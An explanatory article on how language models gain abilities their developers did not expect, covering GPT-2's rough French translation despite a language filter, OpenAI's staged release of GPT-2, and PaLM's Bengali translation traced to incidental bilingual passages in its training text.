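# Unexpected abilities in scaled language models: GPT-2's translation and the difficulty of knowing what a new model can do

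## How language models are trained and tested, and three ways an ability can be unexpected

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. It can write by repeatedly picking a likely one. The models behind today's chatbots all began by learning to make these estimates, and they did nothing else for most of their training. Yet they can translate, write software and do arithmetic, and more than once their developers have found out what a new model could do only after training it. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 produced rough translations from French, although its developers had filtered non-English pages out of its training text. By 2026 the stakes were much higher, because the ability found in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was attacking computer systems.

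Whether such an episode deserves the word "surprise" depends on details of how developers train these models and how they test them.

### Predicting the next token

Take the sentence "The baker put the bread in the oven." A program first cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the opening tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The baker put the bread in the", a half-decent model puts much of its probability on "oven", some on "bag" or "basket", and next to none on "Tuesday". Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole passage:

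p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "oven" and the model gave it 50%, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 5% the loss is about 3.0, and at 100% it is zero. Training loss is the average of these losses over the training text, and lower is better. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure nudges the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

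The scale of a language model refers to its number of parameters, the amount of data it is trained on, and the computation used in training, which grows roughly with the product of the other two. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters on the same dataset, WebText, which contains 40 gigabytes of text from some 8 million web documents. Comparing those four models therefore isolates the effect of the number of parameters fairly well. Many later comparisons do not, because developers who build a bigger model usually train it on more text as well, which can include new kinds of text. Attributing an ability to scale can therefore leave unclear which of these changes produced it.

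### Why one objective can teach many tasks

Radford and colleagues argue that learning to predict the next token might teach a program to translate. A single task, such as translation, amounts to estimating p(output | input). A program that does several tasks must also take the task into account, so it needs p(output | input, task). Ordinary language can express the task, input and output in one string, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by the English text and then the French text. Conventional translation training computes the loss only on the French text, while next-token prediction computes it on the whole string. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible.

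That statement is about a perfect predictor, and Radford and colleagues acknowledge that it is far from practice. They call the setting somewhat toy-like, and in their preliminary experiments models learned tasks this way much more slowly than under explicit supervision. They describe the idea that it would work on messy web text as speculation, which they meant GPT-2 to test.

Ordinary web text contains many incidental examples of tasks such as translation. In one WebText passage, a man says he hates the word "perfume" but finds it somewhat better in French, and then gives the French word, "parfum". Suppose that a model with no ability in French gives "parfum" a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9, while a model with a little ability gives it one in two, for a loss of 0.69. Training on such passages pushes the parameters towards the second model. But if words like this make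 up one token in a million, the improvement lowers the average loss by only about 0.000006. A model can therefore gain an ability that people care about a great deal without any noticeable change in its training loss.

The argument shows that a model able to do the task would predict better, but a model could also predict better without doing the task, by getting the token right in some simpler way. When Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on questions about a document, they noticed that it often answered "who" questions simply by giving a name from the document. Memorisation is another possible shortcut. They also checked how many eight-token sequences from common test sets occurred in WebText, and found an average overlap of 3.2%, which gave a small but consistent boost to the scores. An impressive test result therefore isn't enough to show which ability produced it.

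### Getting the task out again: prompts

After pretraining, a user can get a translation from the model by writing a prompt, which is a text whose most likely continuation is the translation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor GPT-3, set the terms that most researchers now use for prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Translate into French: Where is the station?" A one-shot prompt adds one worked example. A few-shot prompt adds as many examples as fit in the text the model can process at once, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay the same in all three cases, because the examples change only the text it continues.

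Older papers can mislead readers because they use "zero-shot" differently. Radford and colleagues described GPT-2's results as zero-shot, meaning that they had not trained the model further for the task. Their translation prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, which made it a few-shot prompt by the definitions of 2020.

Changing the prompt sometimes affects a model's score only slightly. On a test of questions about a passage, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. In other cases, the prompt changes what a tester would conclude about the model's abilities. Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after the text, internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" that often introduces a summary. With that hint, GPT-2 averaged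 21.4 on ROUGE, a score for the overlap between a summary and a human-written one. Without it, the average was 15.0. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so the hint moved GPT-2 from clearly worse than random picking to marginally better. Neither result is impressive, but an evaluator who left out the hint would have missed that the model could produce anything like a summary. Finding the prompts, tools, budget or further training that bring out a model's best performance is known as elicitation, and it is a large part of testing.

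### Scoring a translation

Most of the translation results in this field come as BLEU scores. BLEU compares a model's output with a human reference translation by counting shared word sequences, from single words up to runs of four. For each length it computes a precision, the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a penalty for outputs that are too short:

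BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. Without the penalty, a model could score well by outputting only a few words likely to be in the reference. Repeating one of those words doesn't help, because a word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference.

Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* scores two candidate translations against the reference "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." The first candidate is "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars." Counting the full stop as a token, 9 of its 11 single tokens match the reference, as do 5 of 10 pairs, 2 of 9 triples and 1 of 8 runs of four. The geometric mean of these four precisions is about 0.33. Multiplying it by a brevity penalty of 0.83 gives a score of 0.27, or 27 on the usual 0 to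 100 scale. The second candidate is "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars." Most people would call this a good translation, but it shares no run of four tokens with the reference, so one of its four precisions is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

This is why BLEU is meant for whole collections of sentences, where the counts are pooled and one unlucky sentence has little effect on the score. BLEU also has faults that a larger collection doesn't fix. According to Google Cloud, dropping the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely lowering the score, and dropping an "a" lowers it as much as writing ESA for NASA. As a rough guide, Google Cloud describes translations that score under 10 as almost useless and those that score from 10 to 19 as hard to get the gist of. In the 20s the gist is clear but the grammar has serious errors, and from 30 to 40 the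 translations are understandable to good. A related score, chrF, compares short runs of characters instead of words, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending still earns partial credit.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A test score records what a model did under one prompt on one set of questions, but developers and regulators mostly want to know what it *can* do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. It also cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue in statistical terms that benchmark results are inferences about capability, although researchers present them as measurements. Each inference rests on a theory, usually unstated,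 of what it means to be capable at the task.

A system's tendencies can keep its test score from reflecting its abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that must choose the pot with more money but has a slight preference for red things. It chooses a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $101, but when the blue pot has $200, it chooses the blue one. The system can compare the numbers, but an evaluator who saw only the first choice might conclude that it couldn't.

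Abilities and tendencies are also modelled differently. In a standard model from educational testing, the probability of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is the sharpness of the transition and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). More ability never lowers this probability. But a test-taker can have too little or too much of a tendency such as caution, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, to make success most likely in a middle range. In their experiments, estimates of ability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone.

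Regulators also distinguish between a model's capabilities and its propensities. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine both when they look for sources of serious risk. One example of a propensity is a tendency to hallucinate, or state made-up things as fact.

A model that reliably succeeds on fresh questions has the ability being tested, or something so close to it that the difference rarely matters. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may have received a poor prompt, or may have been trained to decline. A chatbot that refuses every request to write an attack program will score zero on a test of writing them, even if it is able to write one.

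### Three senses of "unexpected"

People call an ability unexpected for at least three reasons, and they often switch between them without noticing. Invented examples make the reasons easier to tell apart.

An ability can be unintended, meaning that the developers did not train for it. Suppose a company trains three models of increasing size on cookery websites so that they can suggest recipes. The developers don't consider unit conversion, but recipes often list both cups and grams, and the two smaller models turn out to convert 20% and 40% of test quantities correctly. The engineers extrapolate to 60% for the largest model and measure 61% on the day its training ends. The ability is unintended even though the engineers predicted it and found it immediately.

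An ability can be unforecast: the smaller models gave no sign of it. A second company wants a model that solves sudoku and adds a million solved puzzles to the training text. Its models of one, two and four billion parameters solve none of 200 test puzzles, so the engineers expect nothing of the eight-billion-parameter model either. It solves 140. The company trained for this ability and tested for it on the first day, and still got the forecast badly wrong. (Researchers often call such an ability emergent, a word with a long dispute attached to it.)

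An ability can also be found late. A third company deliberately includes transcripts of Morse code in its training data. It predicts 70% accuracy for its next model, based on the steady progress of its smaller ones. But the test for the finished model has a formatting error that strips out the gaps between letters. The model scores zero, and the company concludes that it hasn't learned Morse code. The company had aimed for this ability and predicted it correctly, but it goes unnoticed for eight months, until a customer types in Morse code with the gaps intact and gets 70% accuracy.

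Real cases mix these senses, and each sense needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that an ability was unintended requires knowing what the developers put into the training data and what they tried to keep out. A model can still learn an unintended ability from examples in its training data. The cookery models had plenty of them, so their skill with grams did not come from scale alone. Showing that an ability was unforecast requires the smaller models' scores and, ideally, a prediction written down beforehand. Without these, "nobody predicted it" may only mean that nobody tried. For an ability found late, the dates and the prompts are the most important evidence. If the customer's prompt works on the unchanged model, the model had the ability all along. If whoever found the ability also gave the model new tools or further training, it is much harder to tell how much of it the model already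 had.

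## GPT-2 and French translation (2019)

GPT-2's rough French translation is one of the earliest cases of an ability that surprised a language model's own developers. The case is unusually easy to examine because Radford and colleagues described what they included in the training text and what they tried to exclude. When the translation result surprised them, they measured how much French the text still contained.

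### The training text and its filter

Radford and colleagues wanted web pages on as many subjects as possible, because they hoped a varied collection would contain demonstrations of many tasks. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but it had serious quality problems, including a lot of unintelligible text. Other researchers had dealt with this by keeping only the pages most similar to the test they wanted their model to pass. Radford and colleagues didn't want to assume which tasks the model would perform, so they relied on Reddit users to select the pages.

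Reddit is a discussion site where people vote on each other's posts. To build WebText, Radford and colleagues collected every outside page whose Reddit link had earned at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval, which gave them 45 million links. For the version used in the paper, they left out links created after December 2017, removed duplicates and cleaned up the text, which left about 8 million documents. They also removed every Wikipedia page, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

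The language filter for GPT-2's training data removed documents in which less than half of the content was in English, according to OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Because the filter worked on whole documents, an English article that quoted a French politician and then translated the quotation would have passed easily.

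GPT-2 could also process whatever French remained. Radford and colleagues built its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, so the model could read and write any string of characters. With a vocabulary of only whole English words, it could not have written "déjà".

### The test and the scores

Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a few-shot prompt of English and French sentence pairs, followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 continued the text by greedy decoding, outputting the most probable token at every step. The researchers took the first sentence it produced as the translation. The test sentences came from WMT-14, a standard test set for machine translation.

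GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its counterpart in a bilingual word list that earlier researchers had derived automatically. It scored 11.5 from French into English, beating several early "unsupervised" translation systems, which are trained on plenty of text in each language but no text paired with its translation. The best unsupervised system at the time scored 33.5. By Google Cloud's rough guide to BLEU, GPT-2's translations into French were almost useless, and a reader would have struggled to get the gist of its translations into English.

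GPT-2 beat the early unsupervised systems despite having seen very little French, which was impressive, but the comparison is not quite equal. Those systems typically learned from about 500 times as much French, without any translated sentences. Some of the French in GPT-2's training data came with an English translation, and the prompt supplied a few more translated examples.

### Why translating into English worked better

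Radford and colleagues put the gap between the two directions down to GPT-2's strong command of English. Bayes' rule makes this more precise. For a given French sentence,

p(English | French) ∝ p(French | English) × p(English)

The first factor on the right depends on knowing how the two languages correspond. The second is the plausibility of the English sentence on its own, which GPT-2 had learned from almost 40 gigabytes of text. For translation into French, the second factor becomes p(French), and GPT-2 had far less text to learn that from. GPT-2 doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but the formula shows why a translator with limited knowledge of the correspondence does better when translating into the language it knows well.

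The sample translations in the paper fit this explanation. In one French test sentence, a man explains that his free hernia operation would allow him to work again. GPT-2's English version says that "the operation gratuity he had been promised" "would not allow him to travel". The English is close to normal, but the translation is badly wrong. GPT-2 rendered "gratuite" (free) as "gratuity" and "travailler" (to work) as "travel". The translation also leaves out the hernia and adds a "not" that reverses the meaning.

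GPT-2's French translation of the same sentence starts acceptably, with a man explaining something, but then loops on "le fonctionnement de la hernia fonctionnelle" and ends by repeating "j'ai réussi" ("I succeeded"). It also uses "hernia" instead of the French word "hernie". GPT-2's French sentences broke down, whereas its English stayed coherent and its errors were mostly in meaning.

In another sample, GPT-2 added details it had learned in English, expanding the French sentence's "M. Kerry" to "Secretary of State John Kerry". It also wrote "indeniable", the French word "indéniable" without its accent, in an English sentence. In a passage about a record album, it left "sessions studio inédites" (unreleased studio sessions) in French.

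These examples raise the possibility that GPT-2 was mostly spotting words that look alike in the two languages and writing plausible English around them. English and French share many such words, along with names and numbers, and every match counts towards BLEU. It would help to know the score of a program that simply copies the French sentence, but Radford and colleagues don't report one. Still, GPT-2 had learned at least a little French, because lookalikes can't explain everything it translated. In the hernia sentence, it translated "lui permettrait de" as "allow him to" (with the wrong "not" in front), and neither "lui" nor "permettrait" looks like the English word GPT-2 used for it.

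### Ten megabytes of French

Radford and colleagues write that the result surprised them because they had deliberately removed non-English pages. To check that the filter had worked, they ran a language detector over WebText, and it found only 10 megabytes of French. As a share of the whole corpus, this is

10 MB ÷ 40,000 MB = 0.00025, or 0.025%

French made up one byte in every 4,000 of GPT-2's training data. At about six bytes per word, that is some 1.7 million words, or perhaps fifteen to twenty novels. A person could learn to read French from that many novels and a dictionary, but researchers working on unsupervised translation typically used around 5 gigabytes of text.

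The check showed that WebText contained little French, but didn't measure how useful that French was for learning to translate. A page-level filter tends to remove French novels and newspapers but keep French that appears inside English articles, where writers usually explain foreign phrases. Much of the remaining French may therefore have been the kind most helpful for learning to translate. The language detector may also have missed isolated words and short phrases, since it needs longer text to identify a language.

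Radford and colleagues print several examples of translations that they found in WebText. One is from an article about a Canadian political candidate who had written "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose". The journalist adds a translation for English readers: "Lie lie and something will always remain." In another, the writer claims not to be the cleverest man in the world, says in French "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", and supplies "I'm not a fool" in square brackets. A third passage discusses the question "As-tu aller au cinéma?", giving both a natural English version and a word-for-word one. (The French is wrong, as it should be "Es-tu allé au cinéma?", so GPT-2's lessons were not always good ones.)

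Knowing some French makes such passages easier to predict, and Solaiman and colleagues state that translated phrases in the dataset contributed to GPT-2's translation ability. This is very plausible, but neither they nor Radford and colleagues tested it. A direct test would be to train a second GPT-2 on WebText with the translated phrases removed and see how far the score falls. The 10 megabytes figure measures French text in general, not translated French, so the GPT-2 work includes no count of translated passages. Researchers later counted such passages in the training text of PaLM, a much larger model from Google.

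### How unexpected the result was

The ability was unintended in a practical sense, because nobody at OpenAI trained GPT-2 for translation and the filter made it harder to learn. But Radford and colleagues had speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from demonstrations in ordinary text, and all the demonstrations they printed were translations between English and French. They also tested GPT-2 on translation, so they must have thought it had some chance of working.

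Their surprise therefore seems to have been about how well GPT-2 translated, given how little French it had seen. They don't report what score they had expected, so it is hard to say how surprised they were. The paper also doesn't make clear whether they found the translated passages before running the test, which would have given them a reason to expect some translation, or went looking for them afterwards to explain a result they already had.

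They also describe a precedent as an inspiration for their work. Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, trained models at Google to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its cited sources and web search results. While reading the outputs, they noticed that the models had learned to translate names from English into several other languages, which they call "an unexpected side-effect". One generated article, about an Indian politician called Rohit Viswanath, gives his name in Hindi script in brackets after the English.

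Liu and colleagues did not evaluate these translations systematically. They report that the translated names were often correct, and often did not occur in the real Wikipedia article. They concluded that the models were generally not just copying the names from the source documents, because some of the names were in the wrong language. In one sample, a politician's supposedly Ukrainian name has the Russian spelling, a mistake the model would have been less likely to make if it were copying.

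The models probably learned this from English Wikipedia, where articles about people and places abroad often give the name in its original script right after the title. Liu and colleagues were studying summarization, but they trained their models to reproduce text from nearly 1.9 million Wikipedia articles, which contained many translated names. GPT-2 can't have learned from the same articles, because WebText excluded Wikipedia. But the idea that a model can learn translation from small amounts of parallel text in material collected for another purpose was published a year before GPT-2.

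GPT-2's ability to translate was known from the start, because Radford and colleagues tested for it and reported the scores in the paper that introduced the model.

### Translation scores and model size

Radford and colleagues plotted the French-to-English score for all four of their models. They describe performance across their tasks as improving log-linearly with size, which means that each doubling of the number of parameters adds about the same number of points. They also note that on translation and question answering, models only begin to beat trivial baselines once they are large enough.

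All four models learned from the same text, including the same 10 megabytes of French, and the smaller ones scored lower, which is decent evidence that size mattered. It isn't evidence that size alone produced the ability, because Radford and colleagues never varied the amount of French. We can't tell from their plot what a model of any size would have scored with no French in its training text, although it is hard to see how such a model could have learned what "travailler" means.

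The plot also gives little evidence about how the ability grows. It has only four points, and the largest model is only 13 times the size of the smallest, which isn't enough to distinguish a steady rise from one that speeds up or slows down. BLEU also distorts the low end, where a model that gets only scattered words right scores close to zero. The plot covers only translation into English, and larger models write better English, so part of the improvement could come from more fluent guessing with no better grasp of French. A plot of translation into French would have been informative.

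Radford and colleagues report that all four models still underfitted WebText, meaning that they had not learned all they could from it, and that more training was still lowering the loss on text held back from training. A small model trained for longer might have closed some of the gap.

Solaiman and colleagues made a less formal comparison of the two largest models using Bangla, a language much rarer in WebText and written in a different script. They gave each model the Bangla sentence for "Every day I eat two bananas" and read at least 100 continuations. The second-largest model mostly drifted into English or a mixture of scripts. The largest more often continued in Bangla or related languages, though often the characters didn't form words. Both models were trained on the same text, so the extra parameters had made the model more likely to use the right script but had not given it usable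 Bangla. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the weakness in such languages to the shortage of training text and of English translations.

### The other tasks

Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on several other tasks without further training. Its scores ranged from competitive to barely above chance, with translation in between. In the table, the reading test is scored by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100.

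| Task | GPT-2 | Simple or early comparison | Much stronger comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Above several early unsupervised systems | 33.5, best unsupervised system |
| Questions about a given document (F1) | 55 | Level with or above 3 of 4 baseline systems | 89, human performance |
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences | 32.8, best system |
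| Factual questions (% exactly right) | 4.1 | 1.0, most common answer for each question type | 30 to 50, systems that look up documents |

GPT-2's summaries looked like summaries but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. The effect of size was clearest on factual questions. The smallest model did no better than a program that gives the most common answer for each type of question ("who", "what", "where"), and GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly. It was right 63% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and reports in a footnote that he counted 17 as correct, including three he missed but thought he should have known.

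GPT-2's knowledge for answering factual questions came from WebText, which contains many statements about Charles Darwin and Star Wars. Its French ability is harder to explain because the developers had tried to remove French from the data. GPT-2 was a poor practical tool for all of these tasks, and Radford and colleagues acknowledge that its performance without further training was far from usable.

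### The staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest model. It withheld the larger ones for reasons unrelated to translation. It was worried that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI admitted that there might be harmful uses it could not yet anticipate, and Solaiman and colleagues recall that the company was unsure how to characterise the risk of cheaper disinformation.

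The rest followed in stages, which were meant to give OpenAI time to study each model before releasing a larger one. (The follow-up report gives slightly different parameter counts from the original paper for the same models.)

| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The GPT-2 paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models |
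| August | 774 million | First version of the follow-up report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large models and their effects, describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI monitored public forums for signs that people were misusing the model. Solaiman and colleagues found discussion of misuse, which had died down by mid-May, and a small number of explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it mostly showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was weak, because skilled groups, such as those working for governments, don't usually plan on public forums.

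Outside researchers tested the feared ability more directly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain had each of the three larger models write news stories about North Korea and, without picking out the best ones, showed them to 200 people per model. On a credibility scale from 1 to 10, the stories averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. OpenAI had released the models in stages partly so that findings from smaller models could inform decisions about larger ones, and on this measure the 774-million model was a good guide to the largest.

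OpenAI trained a simple program to tell GPT-2's text from human text, and found that larger models were harder to detect. The program was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful detector raised accuracy on the largest model to about 95%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism gave GPT-2 further training on four sets of extremist writings, from white-supremacist manifestos to speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The resulting models produced propaganda that mostly matched the ideology of their source texts, and an existing detector caught much less of it than of ordinary GPT-2 text. Testing only the model that OpenAI was releasing would have missed this, because a little extra training changed what people could use it to produce.

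Other people found uses for GPT-2 that had little to do with fake news. Solaiman and colleagues list code completion, grammar correction, poetry, chatbots and a text adventure game. Many of these also involved further training. The code-completion tool, Deep TabNine, was trained on around two million software files, so its skill is weak evidence of what GPT-2 could do at release. But the tool does show how hard it would have been to list every use in February.

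Holding back the largest model also became less useful over time. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable. A withheld model can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer at first offered it only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the model 12 days later. The paper also reports that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 started a debate, though some researchers still recommend the method.

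Releasing a model slowly helps people find unexpected uses only if those with early access try enough different things. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use and suggests letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access. An independent board could also protect auditors who might otherwise worry that a developer would cut off their access for publishing unflattering results.

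## PaLM and the translations hidden in its training text (2022–2026)

On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme "60 Minutes" reported that a Google language model had learned Bengali, supposedly without being trained on it. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, told viewers that after "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali, it can now translate all of Bengali". According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, the presenter, Scott Pelley, described this as an example of AI systems teaching themselves unexpected skills. Quartz repeated the claim that the model had taught itself Bengali.

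The system was PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, 360 times as many as GPT-2. If the broadcast was right, PaLM's ability to translate Bengali was much stranger than GPT-2's ability to translate French, because GPT-2 had at least seen 10 megabytes of French.

### How much Bengali PaLM had seen

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out on Twitter that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data, while Fox News reported 0.006%.

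The higher figure is almost certainly the right one, because it fits a separate count. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training text for 44 languages other than English. They found 826,933 passages in Bengali, and their other figures imply a total of about 2.5 billion passages, which makes Bengali's share about 0.03%. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so a share of 0.026% comes to

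0.00026 × 780 billion ≈ 200 million tokens

Even at five tokens per Bengali word, PaLM's training text contained 40 million words of Bengali, more than 20 times the number of French words in GPT-2's. By coincidence, the two languages made up almost the same small share of their datasets, but PaLM's dataset was much larger.

Google's spokesman, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM was not trained on Bengali. He said Google had trained it only to complete sentences, and that it had learned to translate and answer questions on its own. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a stronger claim when he demonstrated PaLM on stage in 2022, saying that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

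Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, found 43,046 pairs of English and Bengali sentences that appeared to be translations of each other. Their software will have made some mistakes, but it is hard to believe it was wrong about every pair. They published the count a year after Pichai's speech, so he may not have known about the pairs.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the phrase "all of Bengali" and asked how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues partly answered this question using FLORES-101, a test set of English Wikipedia sentences with translations into many languages. PaLM scored 30.8 BLEU from Bengali into English with a zero-shot prompt and 35.4 with five examples in the prompt. Google Cloud's rough guide puts both scores in the "understandable to good" range, so PaLM could translate Bengali fairly well, at least for Wikipedia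 sentences.

Mitchell's explanation was that a prompt in Bengali brings out what a model has already learned about Bengali. That explains how PaLM could write Bengali, but it doesn't fully explain how it could translate. A model could in principle be trained on millions of pages in each of two languages without learning which of their words correspond.

### Foreign text in "English" datasets

Researchers had already faced a similar puzzle when several models that were supposed to know only English handled other languages surprisingly well. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) checked whether the training text really was English.

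They ran a language detector over every line of five widely used datasets and a large sample of a sixth. Each dataset contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of non-English text. This was always less than 1% of the total, which is within the error rate of a good language detector. Web text tended to contain the largest shares. Even C4, a web dataset whose developers had used a classifier to filter out other languages, contained plenty.

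One of the six was OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's WebText. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the lines the detector had flagged in it and found that 175 were entirely in another language and only two contained a translation. The count of two probably understates the amount of parallel text, because a French line with its English translation on the next line would count as purely French.

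They then tested three kinds of "English" model on more than 50 languages. In one test, the models had to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. RoBERTa did better in languages that were more common in its training data, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes (1 would be a perfect match). How closely a language's grammar resembled English mattered less.

The relationship was weaker for the other two models, BERT and T5. Blevins and Zettlemoyer think this is because BERT and T5, unlike RoBERTa, lack many non-Latin characters in their vocabularies and replace them with a placeholder, which hides the original text from the model.

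None of these tests involved translation, and a correlation can't prove that the foreign text caused the ability. But the study made it much harder to trust a developer's claim that a model's training data contained no text in a given language.

### Searching 780 billion tokens for translations

PaLM differs from GPT-2 in that Google included other languages on purpose. It did not set out to include translations. Briakou and colleagues use the term "incidental bilingualism" for text in two languages that gets into the training data unintentionally, and they searched for it in four steps:

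1. They divided the training text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document. PaLM processed text in blocks of this length, so a sentence and a translation much further apart would never have appeared together during training.
2. A program labelled the language of every token. They counted a passage as bilingual if it had at least ten consecutive tokens of English and at least five consecutive tokens of another language. English needed a longer run because the program applied the English label too often.
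3. They split each bilingual passage into sentences and converted every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. The program they used, LaBSE, gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever language they are in. For each sentence in the language with fewer sentences, they found the closest match in the other language.
4. They kept the match if the two vectors, x and y, were close enough:

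   1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|) < 0.6

The left-hand side is zero when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers also discarded likely mistakes, such as pairs where one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

They found that 1.4% of the passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. They reported more than 30 million translation pairs across the 44 languages, although their figures for the individual languages add up to about 28 million. French had the most, at 6.6 million, and Gujarati the fewest, at 5,333.

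Briakou and colleagues also read 100 of the English–French passages. Only 20 contained translations. Another 20 had text with related meanings, such as a French quotation from a novel next to an English critic's interpretation of it. In 55 passages, the French and English text weren't related in meaning. People switched languages mid-conversation, authors cited French titles, or unrelated texts shared a web page. The language-labelling program had mislabelled the remaining five.

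To check that the pairs were real translations, the researchers used them to train a conventional French-to-English translation system from scratch. With 3.3 million pairs, it scored 37.3 BLEU, nearly as high as the 38.1 it scored with an equal number of pairs from WMT, a standard collection for training translation systems.

The search will also have missed many translations. It covered only language pairs that included English, and it could not detect translations of single words or phrases. It would have overlooked the WebText passage about the French word "parfum", since one word is below the five-token minimum.

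Languages with more ordinary text in PaLM's training data also tended to have more passages with translations (correlation 0.94). French had about one such passage for every 57 passages in French, and Bengali had one for every 51. Anyone who knew how much Bengali was in the training data could have guessed that it also included translations.

It would still be surprising if 43,046 pairs alone could teach a model Bengali vocabulary. The smallest set of French pairs that Briakou and colleagues used to train their conventional system was more than ten times larger. PaLM may have combined the Bengali pairs with its 200 million tokens of Bengali and what it had learned from other languages, but Briakou and colleagues did not test this.

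### Prompts copied from the training text

Some of the translations had labels, and Briakou and colleagues collected the labels to use as prompts. Researchers usually prompted models with the English name of each language, as in "French:". This label appeared next to 415 of the French pairs, but others were labelled "FR:" (177 times), "Traduction:" (148) or "Français:" (48).

When PaLM translated from English, replacing each language's English name in the prompt with its native name raised the average zero-shot score from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a metric that compares short runs of characters. The choice of name made little difference when PaLM translated into English.

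Most of the gain came from getting PaLM to answer in the right language, which it did 69% of the time with the English names and 97% of the time with the native names. The score for Russian rose from 32.4 to 55.3 and the score for Bengali from 27.8 to 43.5. But the score for Indonesian fell from 58.9 to 27.3, because PaLM wrote in Indonesian only about a quarter of the time when given the native name.

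PaLM's Bengali gain probably arose because Bengali script in a prompt makes more Bengali script a likely continuation. The gain can't be due to PaLM recognising a familiar label, because the only Bengali label in the researchers' list, the English "Bengali:", occurred just twice.

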